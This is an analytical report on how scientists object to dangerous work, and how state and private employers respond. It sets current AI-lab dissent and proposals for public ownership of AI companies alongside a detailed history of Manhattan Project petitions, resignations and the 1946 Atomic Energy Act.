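# Researchers' power to object or refuse in government and private AI development

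## Ways to object, and what government and private employers can do about it

Scientists and engineers who work on dangerous technology sometimes conclude that it should stop, slow down or change direction. They can write memos, turn down assignments, resign or go to the press, and their employer can listen to them, ignore them or punish them. Most of the historical evidence about such objections comes from government nuclear weapons programmes from the 1940s onward. Since about 2018, more has come from private AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models. It is not obvious whether scientists have more power to change the work in government programmes or in private labs.

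Public ownership of AI companies became a practical question in 2026. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public...* that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% public stake in AI companies, President Donald Trump had spoken of a "partnership" with the American public, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Sanders that he favoured public equity at some lower level. A public stake can fall well short of nationalization, in which the state owns AI development or has the final say over it. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), called for expropriating the companies outright. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejected the whole idea, arguing that every big change in information technology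 brings the same calls for central management.

Lab staff also protested publicly during the same months. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon explained his resignation from Anthropic to Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." If the government took over such companies, it would become the employer of people like these and would have different ways of responding to their objections than a private company has.

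### Exit, voice and two additions

The usual starting point is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, but Hirschman thought each group needed to consider both. *Taking voice seriously*, a later restatement, includes two of his examples: union members with bad leaders can quit the union as well as campaign inside it, and parents unhappy with a public school can move their child to a private one.

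Much of the book is about how exit and voice interfere with each other. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway failed to improve even though it was losing business to trucks. Easy exit had weakened voice, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks. Their departure did the railway's managers little harm, since the government covered its losses. But exit can also strengthen voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Loyalty keeps people inside long enough to argue, though someone who would never leave can't threaten to.

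Whether researchers complain, and whether the lab listens, depends a lot on whom their departure would hurt. If it would hurt the lab badly but the researcher little, a complaint carries weight. If it would hurt neither much, the researcher may simply leave without complaining. A researcher who would lose a great deal by leaving, and whom the lab could replace in a month, has good reason to keep quiet.

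Hirschman also described cases in which exit does not free a person from the problem. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, whereas a driver who switches to another make is rid of the bad car. Hirschman used this to explain why so few American officials resigned over Vietnam. Each could believe that staying prevented something worse, and this reason seemed stronger as the policy got worse. He was suspicious of the reasoning because an in-house dissenter whose views are predictable is easy to discount. A researcher who thinks a bomb or an AI system endangers everybody faces the same problem, because resigning does not remove the danger.

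Hirschman's book treated voice as a burden, because complaining takes time and effort, and exit as generally free of burden. He later found fault with this reasoning. He called it appropriate to "normalcy" and wrote that the American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, had reminded him that speaking out is not always a burden to the people who do it. Exit can also be a burden, and it often is for weapons scientists and AI researchers.

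Employees have options that a railway passenger lacks, so this report adds refusal and disclosure to voice and exit. Voice, for a researcher, is arguing for a change from inside, through memos, committees, petitions or votes. Exit is leaving the organisation or declining to join it. Refusal, which falls between the two, is declining a particular task or project while keeping the job. It works best where the employer has other work for the person, which a laboratory with a single purpose may not. Disclosure is telling someone outside, such as a regulator, a legislature, an auditor, a journalist or the public. Any of these counts as an objection if the aim is to stop, slow or redirect the work. People often combine them; for example, Coxon's resignation was exit and the interview about it was disclosure.

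### The range from private company to state project

Most of the interesting cases lie between fully private and fully government AI development. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure of a company as the extreme case and gives more weight to who holds the model, who may use it, who can release it and who has the final say. In the escalation it lays out for the United States, the government first gains visibility into what the labs do. Conditions on training and release come next, followed by classified work and priority access to hardware. A takeover becomes a serious option only if all of these steps fail or a crisis hits. Soft nationalization is the common name for the middle of this range, where state control grows while the labs stay privately owned.

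The table below follows that escalation and adds the contractor-run laboratory, which the history of nuclear weapons makes hard to leave out.

| Arrangement | What the state has | What changes for a researcher who objects |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | Ordinary law | Managers and the board decide, and only the company can punish |
| Reporting duties | Sight of large training runs, test results and incidents | An official outside the company now knows enough to understand a complaint |
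| Conditions and priority access | A say over some releases, or first call on models and computing power | Managers can no longer grant every request, even if they agree with it |
| Classified work | Secret projects inside the company | The researcher needs official permission to see the work, and cannot discuss it freely |
| State-owned laboratory, contractor's staff | Ownership, budget and programme | The researcher answers to both a contractor and a government agency |
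| Full state ownership | Everything, including the payroll | Appeals go up a civil or military chain to ministers and legislators |

A public fund could own half of a company's shares without controlling the company, leaving the same managers in charge, depending on the voting rights attached to the shares. Control without ownership is also common. The Cairo Review describes how Beijing can steer privately owned AI firms through model registration, procurement, party channels and the allocation of computing power, and so has less need to seize them.

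Talk of a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually gives too little attention to the contractor arrangement. The US government owned Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, but the University of California ran it as sole contractor from 1943 to 2006. The university also ran the Livermore weapons laboratory from 1952 to 2007. The telephone company AT&T managed Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, from 1949 to 1993, and the chemical company DuPont built and first operated the plutonium works at Hanford. Many of the best-known scientists in the US nuclear weapons programme therefore worked for a university or a firm, while a federal agency directed the work and controlled access to information.

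This arrangement gave objectors an extra channel as well as an extra boss. University of California faculty members campaigned for decades to end the weapons contracts, which no group of army officers could have done, but the university's regents kept renewing them. Changing who manages a weapons laboratory does not necessarily change its purpose. Britain moved its warhead establishment at Aldermaston to private management in 1993 and back to the Ministry of Defence in 2021, and the work continued under both.

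### What each employer can do to an objector

The state's first tool is secrecy law, which can cover disclosures even by people the state has never employed. In the United States, the Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to pass defence secrets to people with no right to them. The atomic energy legislation of 1946 and 1954 went further and made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, inside or outside government. In 1979 the government used the 1954 Act to win a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to secret files and had worked the material out from open sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

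A government can also withdraw a researcher's security clearance, the official permission to see secret information. Without one, a person cannot do secret work for any employer, so losing it can end a career in the field without a trial or even a formal dismissal. The clearance process may also keep likely objectors out, because investigators look into applicants' associations and loyalties. Even cleared scientists normally learn only what their task requires, so they may not know about plans they would object to. Surveillance makes petitions harder to organise, since security officers may be reading the mail. Finally, the government can prosecute objectors, who may go to prison.

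Governments also use contracts. In 1977, former CIA officer Frank Snepp published a book on the fall of Saigon without the agency review he had agreed to. In 1980, the Supreme Court awarded the government the book's profits, even though the government had not argued in court that the book contained classified information.

A company's most direct tool is dismissal, and American firms can dismiss most employees at any time for almost any reason. AI labs also have a more unusual tool, which is equity. Companies commonly promise employees shares that vest, or become their own, over several years, and employees who leave before the vesting date lose them. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. This was a real financial cost, but it differs from retaliation, which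 means punishing someone for objecting, because the date was fixed in advance and Anthropic did not have to do anything for the loss to happen. An ordinary pay arrangement can discourage employees from leaving even if no one intends it to.

Private employers can use contracts to limit what researchers say. A confidentiality agreement restricts what staff may reveal, and a non-disparagement agreement bars current or former staff from criticising the company at all. A company can sue for breach of either, or for misuse of trade secrets, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive for an individual to defend. Companies, like governments, can also monitor work accounts and devices.

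A company cannot imprison anyone, and it has little power over a researcher's career elsewhere. California, home to several of the leading labs, voids most clauses that forbid a departing employee to join a competitor, so a researcher who quits one lab there can often start at another within weeks. By contrast, a researcher who loses a security clearance is shut out of all classified work at once. But government employees may have job protections that company researchers lack, so the government is not the harsher employer in every respect.

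The same researcher can also face both sets of tools. An article in the Cairo Review predicts that American labs will come to resemble defence contractors, with private owners, classified projects and cleared staff. A researcher who objected in such a lab could lose both their shares and their clearance. The article also predicts that "if employees revolt against defense work", officials will look for legal powers, purchasing leverage and security classifications rather than wait for the market to resolve the problem. If that is right, soft nationalization could weaken refusal in particular, because managers who were willing to give way to their staff might no longer be free to do so.

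### How to tell whether an objection worked

Counting protests says little about power. Three things are worth finding out in each case.

An objection needs to reach the person who decides before the decision is made. A petition can collect many signatures but reach only someone without authority, or arrive too late. It also matters who has the power to decide. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to act, although its signers worked for companies. They said competition presses each company not to slow down alone. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the people who object and the people who decide can overlap.

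An account of the consequences of objecting should include any loss of job, money, clearance, friendships or liberty, as well as the effect on colleagues, which is harder to see. One public punishment may silence a hundred people who are then never punished themselves, and a tally of punishments alone would make that workplace look tolerant.

It is hardest to establish whether an objection stopped, slowed or changed the work, because projects also end for lack of money, for technical reasons or because a war ends. Good evidence would be a decision-maker's own papers giving the objection as a reason, or a change soon after the objection with no other obvious cause. It is also necessary to check whether the work moved elsewhere. If a company drops a contract and a competitor picks it up, the staff may have changed only their employer's conduct.

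### What muddies the comparison

War is the most obvious difference between cases. A physicist who objected in 1944 faced a different kind of pressure from an engineer who signs a petition in peacetime, regardless of employer.

Secrecy and state ownership need not go together, although the famous state programmes were secret. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, belongs to its member states, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Lockheed's Skunk Works, which built spy planes, was a secret operation inside a private company. If objectors at Los Alamos had little influence, the cause may have been secrecy rather than state ownership, and objectors at a private lab that locked down its research might have just as little.

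People whom an employer cannot replace can also bargain over almost anything, whether they work in a ministry or a start-up. This advantage may not last in AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and a lab that can run much of its research with AI systems has less to fear from a walkout.

Objectors also want different things. Some do not want the technology built at all. Others will build it but oppose a particular use or customer, and others accept the technology and its uses but want the work to go more slowly. A company can give up one customer and keep the product, so objections to use are probably easier to grant than objections to pace. Comparing a state that refused to cancel a weapon with a company that dropped a contract would show the effect of the size of the request more than the effect of the employer.

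Finally, the well-documented cases are a biased sample. People remember the objectors who suffered dramatically or won, while a private conversation that ended a bad project leaves little trace. The available evidence also differs between government and private employers. Governments keep files and often open them after some decades, so historians can read what generals and officials said privately about the scientists. Companies have no general duty to open their files, and much of what outsiders know about dissent in AI labs comes from staff who chose to talk and reporters who found them.

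## The Manhattan Project: report, petition and resignation, 1942–1945

The American effort to build an atomic bomb began as civilian research. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the wartime science administrator Vannevar Bush decided in late 1941 that a bomb might be ready in time for the war, and that the existing committee was not organised for an all-out effort. Building a bomb also required purchasing and construction on an enormous scale, so, as The New York Review of Books recounts, the government handed the project in 1942 to a new Army district commanded by General Leslie Groves.

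Groves controlled security, but many of the scientists worked in university-run laboratories. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab), led by the physicist Arthur Compton, built the first reactor. Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran a pilot plant for making plutonium, and Los Alamos designed and assembled the bombs.

Groves also insisted on compartmentalization, which meant telling each worker only what the job required. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) reports that many employees did not know they were making a bomb, so only a small group at any site could consider signing a protest. The people who did know had trouble finding each other. John Simpson, a young Met Lab physicist quoted in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), did not know that senior colleagues in his own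 laboratory were discussing the same worries he had about the bomb. The Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway.

The timing of the work also weakened the objectors. By 1944 the Met Lab in Chicago had largely solved its main problems, and its scientists had time to think about what would happen after the war. Scientists at Los Alamos were racing to finish the weapon. Most of the objections therefore came from Chicago when the Army no longer depended much on the work there, while the people who could have delayed the bomb were too busy to discuss it. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, said with regret near the end of his life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

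### Declining to join, and leaving

At least one physicist, Lise Meitner, refused to take part at all. She and her nephew Otto Frisch had given the first physical explanation of nuclear fission, and she was in exile in Sweden when the British invited her in 1943 to join their team at Los Alamos. Writers usually quote her answer as "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", which is also the title of a Mental Floss article. She had no job or clearance at Los Alamos to lose by refusing. Frisch went, and there is no sign that her absence delayed the project.

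Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner that March at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. He later told The New York Review of Books that he had made this decision because of the news about Germany, not the dinner.

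When James Chadwick, who led the British team, passed on the request, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick dossier on Rotblat. Agents believed Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule, for reasons he said had nothing to do with the project. The agents had also invented conversations, with dates that Rotblat could easily disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless.

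He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and officials threatened him with arrest if he did. They agreed on a cover story about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared from the train to New York. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he could not re-enter the United States until 1964 because of the spying accusation.

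Keeping Rotblat from discussing his reasons probably mattered more to the Army than losing one physicist. A resignation can make colleagues ask whether they should leave too, but Rotblat's colleagues heard only that he was worried about his wife. When he later asked why others had stayed after the German threat disappeared, the most common answer was scientific curiosity. Some believed the bomb would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

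Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, has questioned whether he simply walked out. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, summarises Brown's argument. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists in the project who wanted to go home and see their former chief, a known Communist. It suited Chadwick to remove anyone on his team who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. When Rotblat first published the story in 1985, he warned that he had left out personal elements of some importance. He may well have wanted to leave while Chadwick was glad to see him go. If Brown is right, the resignation put even less pressure on the project than it seems to have done.

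The work continued regardless. In March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb, and Groves replied that he had heard no rumours of it. In a memo that Byers quotes, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead".

### Going to the top

Several scientists tried to reach the president privately, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr got furthest. In 1944 he urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to consider sharing the technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for controlling it. Roosevelt was sympathetic, but Churchill angrily refused, and that September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea. Albert Einstein then suggested that scientists inform colleagues abroad themselves, which would not have required a politician's consent.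 Bohr decided against this because he thought scientists should obey the wartime security rules.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at the Met Lab, had drafted the 1939 letter from Einstein to Roosevelt that helped start the project. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum about the danger atomic bombs would pose to the United States once other countries had them. He warned that an enemy could smuggle them ashore in peacetime and leave them in American cities. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk.

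Szilard next used an acquaintance's political connections to approach the new president, Harry Truman, and in late May got an appointment with James Byrnes, whom Truman had chosen as his next secretary of state. Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to Truman. Szilard recalled that Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of eastern Europe and thought that American possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

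Szilard had nonetheless reached Byrnes, one of the people with the most influence over the bomb's use, before the decision was made. Byrnes was Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on atomic energy. On 1 June Byrnes recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and the committee agreed. Byers reports that historians believe Truman made the decision with Byrnes later that day. Szilard was heard despite the secrecy, but Byrnes wanted the advantage over Moscow that Szilard thought would start an arms race.

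### The Franck Report

The Interim Committee heard from scientists through its Scientific Panel, which consisted of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. All four held senior posts in the project, and the rest of the Met Lab had to rely on them to convey its views. Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report* records that the committee also met executives of DuPont, Westinghouse and other contractors on 1 June.

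Compton briefed his staff about the committee on 2 June, though Byers thinks he did not tell them that it would advise immediate use of the bomb. A group of seven, chaired by the German refugee physicist James Franck and including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, then wrote a report. They finished it on 11 June, ten days after the committee had reached its view.

In the *Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) based their argument on how long an American monopoly could last. Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, and the United States could not corner the world's uranium, so other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.) Building more bombs than a rival would not make the United States safe either, because a rival that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American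 industry and population were concentrated in a few large cities.

The remaining option was international control, which they thought depended on trust. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, then the name for the wartime alliance, in a desert or on a barren island. They also suggested that control might work by rationing uranium ore or by keeping accounts of every pound mined.

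Franck and his colleagues left open the possibility of military use. They wrote that after a demonstration, the United States "might perhaps" use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, possibly after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate certain areas. If no agreement on control could be reached, they thought early use even less advisable, because revealing the bomb would start the arms race sooner and shorten the American lead. But they admitted that it might be hard to get money for further work on a weapon nobody had seen, and that other countries might already know about it.

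Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save, although it did discuss "the saving of American lives" and concluded that the loss of international confidence might outweigh it. The museum says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of it, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists.

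The report did reach the Scientific Panel. On 16 June the four members replied that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also suggested telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon beforehand. But *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) points out that the Panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, whereas Franck's group wanted one to impress the allies and prepare the way for arms control after the war.

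The Panel may have been less united than its answer suggested. Three days after Hiroshima, Lawrence's friend Karl Darrow wrote that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and had argued about it with the others for about an hour. Lawrence replied that the discussion had lasted about ten minutes.

On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice. According to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, this was to use the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. One member, Undersecretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, changed his mind and wrote a dissent on 27 June calling for a warning to Japan. He resigned and obtained an interview with Truman, who assured Bard that he had considered the matter carefully. Like Franck, Bard failed to change the decision, although he could argue his case to the president in person.

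### Szilard's petition

Szilard then organised a petition dated 3 July, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it. In a covering letter to colleagues at other sites, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but wanted scientists to go on record on moral grounds. He wrote that many scientists blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty by protesting, while he and his colleagues would risk only the displeasure of the people in charge.

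Szilard rewrote the petition to attract more support. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard dropped a passage comparing American bombing of Japanese cities with German bombing of English ones, and added a warning about rival powers holding such weapons after the war. The signers ranged from the physicist Eugene Wigner to junior chemists and a technician.

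At Oak Ridge the petition prompted several others. Howard Gest, a young chemist there who signed one of them, later went through the archives and reported his findings in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. He found 18 names on a version dated 13 July and at least 67 on another, whose signers wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. With the Chicago names, this makes about 155 signatures. According to the museum, military authorities stopped the collection of signatures at Oak Ridge because the petition implied that a usable bomb existed. Some scientists also opposed the petition. George Parker and D. S. Ballantine wrote a "counterpetition" that accused Szilard's supporters of endangering security and called for winning the war without warning Japan.

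Nobody signed at Los Alamos, the one laboratory where a protest might have delayed the bomb, because the petition never circulated there. Szilard had sent it to the physicist Edward Teller, who consulted Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. Oppenheimer told Teller that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote "I decided to do nothing" and said he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He later said he was ashamed to have let Oppenheimer talk him out of circulating the petition, though Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's view that the two men had never really disagreed. Some accounts say Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest found that he stopped it by persuading Teller, not by giving an order.

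Colleagues urged Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. He gave it to Compton on 19 July, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope for whoever had authority to open the president's mail, because he wanted to keep the signers' names from the Army. Compton passed the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who sent them to Groves on 25 July, the same day the War Department issued the order to drop the bombs.

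Nichols recommended forwarding the petitions to Truman "with the proper comments" because he thought it would help control scientists who had political ideas about the weapon and "confine their activities to proper channels". He wanted the signers to feel they had been heard, and he assured Groves that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans.

Groves kept the papers until 1 August and then sent them to Stimson's office. According to the museum, Stimson was still in Europe, but Gest notes that he had returned from the Potsdam conference on 30 July. Stimson's assistant George Harrison put the papers in a secret file. Truman was still abroad and never saw them. In a memorandum of May 1946, Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained that the papers were not shown to the president because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists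 had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel. The Panel had earlier rejected Franck's proposal. When Gest examined the envelope decades later, he found it roughly torn open, with no marks of receipt.

After the bombings, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret, although it contained no technical information. In a letter to Szilard, an officer guessed that it was classified because readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that could have slowed the work. The petition stayed secret until 1958, whereas Army censors allowed a cut version of the Franck Report to appear in 1946, when the scientists who wrote it and others had begun to lobby in public.

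### What the Chicago scientists wanted

Compton also wanted to know how widely his staff shared Szilard's view, and had the chemist Farrington Daniels hold a secret ballot in mid-July. Daniels asked which of five procedures "comes closest to your choice" for using any new weapons against Japan, according to the text reproduced in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

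| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at the lowest human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then offer another chance to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46% |
| Hold an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
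| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

How to interpret the result depends on what the 69 people who chose the second option understood it to mean. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over empty land, a strike on an isolated base or the destruction of one city. The ballot paper did not define the phrase, though Compton had used it in his June note on the Franck Report to mean an actual attack with the bomb. Nichols added the first two options together and told Groves that most of the better-informed scientists supported the plans. He later gave the figure as 61% in favour of military use. In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third options and got 72% for a demonstration first.

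Only 15% chose the option closest to what the government did, which was to attack one city without warning and another three days later. But only 13% chose to withhold the bomb from military use. Daniels also gave voters no chance to discuss the options before they put a number in an envelope and handed back the paper, so the poll recorded first reactions to a question that many of them may never have been free to talk about.

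### Groves, Szilard and the signers

Groves had distrusted Szilard for years. On 4 July 1945, the date on Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in Washington in 1943. Dannen's *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces the exchange and explains that Groves was looking for evidence that Szilard had disclosed secrets, which would have let Groves have him charged under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard had been discreet "to the point of brusqueness" and had mostly worried about the future of the world. The museum places this search after Hiroshima, but the letters show that Groves began it while Szilard was still collecting signatures.

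Szilard's prediction that signers risked only displeasure was too optimistic in his own case, since Groves, the general in charge, was looking for grounds to prosecute him. Groves never brought a charge, and Szilard kept his post at the Met Lab until 1946, though OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history page, describes him as "something of a pariah" there during the war.

What happened to the others is much less clear. *Truman Urged Not to Use A-Bomb on Japan* repeats a common claim that most of the signers lost their jobs in weapons work as a punishment. The museum says more cautiously that few continued in the field, because many could not get clearance and others did not want to. The best evidence for punishment is a pair of lists in the Army's files, drawn up after the war, that sort the Chicago signers into "important" and "not important" and often give the date they left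 the project. Dannen, in his notes to the final petition, thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists for retaliation. Kirstein, in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, examined the same files and found surveillance but "no evidence of a post-petition purge".

Kirstein's reading is safer. Lists with leaving dates show that someone was watching the signers, but not why they left, and wartime laboratories shrank in peacetime regardless of what their staff had signed. Gest went back to graduate school, with a certificate from Stimson thanking him for his part in producing the bomb. Wigner became research director at Oak Ridge in 1946, and Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Proving a purge would require showing that signers left more often than comparable colleagues who had not signed, and none of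 these accounts shows that.

Groves did want some people removed. In November 1946, as he prepared to hand the project to the civilian commission, he wrote to its chairman, David Lilienthal, that during the war he had cleared certain people despite doubts about their loyalty, because he needed their knowledge. He now saw no reason why the commission could not remove them. He named no one, but Wellerstein guesses that Szilard was among them. These scientists had been protected during the war because they were hard to replace, and they lost that protection once the bomb was finished.

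### How much did they object?

Kirstein mainly argues that historians and officials have exaggerated these scientists' opposition to the bomb. He says none of the reports and petitions opposed its use unconditionally. Compton, Harrison and Arneson described them as if they did, which made them easier to dismiss, and later admirers made the same mistake to praise the scientists. Kirstein even says that Szilard did not depart significantly from the Truman administration's policy.

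Franck's group allowed for military use of the bomb after a demonstration. Szilard's final petition accepted that the United States might have no choice but to use it if Japan refused published surrender terms. The petition's signers had different reasons for signing. Szilard told Compton that some of them favoured using the bomb early, because other countries might distrust the United States if it kept the weapon hidden.

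However, Kirstein underrates the change between the two drafts of the petition. In the body of the first draft, Szilard mentioned surrender terms and said that a Japanese refusal might require the United States to re-examine its position. But at the end he asked Truman, without exception, not to use the bomb in the present phase of the war. In the second draft, he added an exception to the request in case Japan refused the terms. Compton exaggerated when he described the first draft as opposing any use in the war, but he was right that Szilard had softened it to get signatures.

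The claim that Szilard stayed close to government policy is harder to defend. The Interim Committee had advised using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Whether to do so was the choice the government faced that summer, and Franck's group was opposed. It called an unannounced early attack "inadvisable" and wanted the approval of the United Nations and the American public first, which was a demanding condition for a secret weapon in wartime.

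Szilard's final petition was much easier to satisfy. On 26 July the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms for Japan and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic bomb. Japan's government did not accept it. If Truman had read the petition then, he could have decided that he had met its main condition, although Szilard might have objected that the terms were not detailed enough, since they left the emperor's future open. The terms would not have been a concession to the scientists, because Stimson had outlined peace terms to Truman on 2 July, the day before Szilard dated his first draft.

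A demonstration would have been a real but limited change to the plan, since neither Franck nor Szilard asked the Army to stop building bombs. Byers notes that the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, which left time to try a demonstration first. The Interim Committee rejected the idea, and there is no evidence that any of the Chicago documents altered the date, the targets or the decision not to warn Japan.

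## American atomic scientists after the war: the hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1945–1954

The scientists who had failed to change how the United States used the bomb had more success a few months later, when Congress had to decide who would control it. On 3 October 1945, members of Congress introduced the May–Johnson bill, which the Army had helped to draft. It proposed a commission of military and civilian experts to control all forms of atomic energy, with penalties of up to ten years in prison for breaking its secrecy rules. Scientists at the wartime laboratories then exchanged telegrams, letters and calls, according to Daniel Garisto's history for the American Physical Society. By the end of October, they had arranged for delegates from all four of the Manhattan Project's main sites to meet senators in Washington three times a week.

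The scientists could not have lobbied openly in July 1945, when the Army stopped a petition at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed. After Hiroshima everyone knew that, and scientists could argue about the bomb without revealing how it worked. They could also leave. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982) that the division shrank from over thirty scientists to eight in 1946. Most left to return to research and teaching, not to protest, but the Army then had less hold over them. The scientists also had more people to lobby. Truman and a few advisers had decided to drop the bomb, but a bill needed votes in Congress.

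The atomic scientists argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation backed them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, while their own new organisation, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, had a small office and one secretary. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported in 1945 that scientists who thought nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error had talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

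Most of the project's leaders, however, supported the bill. Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, testified for it, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Lawrence, Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Those last three had sat on the wartime Scientific Panel, which the Chicago scientists could now bypass.

Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. It moved the whole programme from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Legislators with their own reasons to distrust military control helped the scientists, but The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* credits the scientists with arguing hardest against it.

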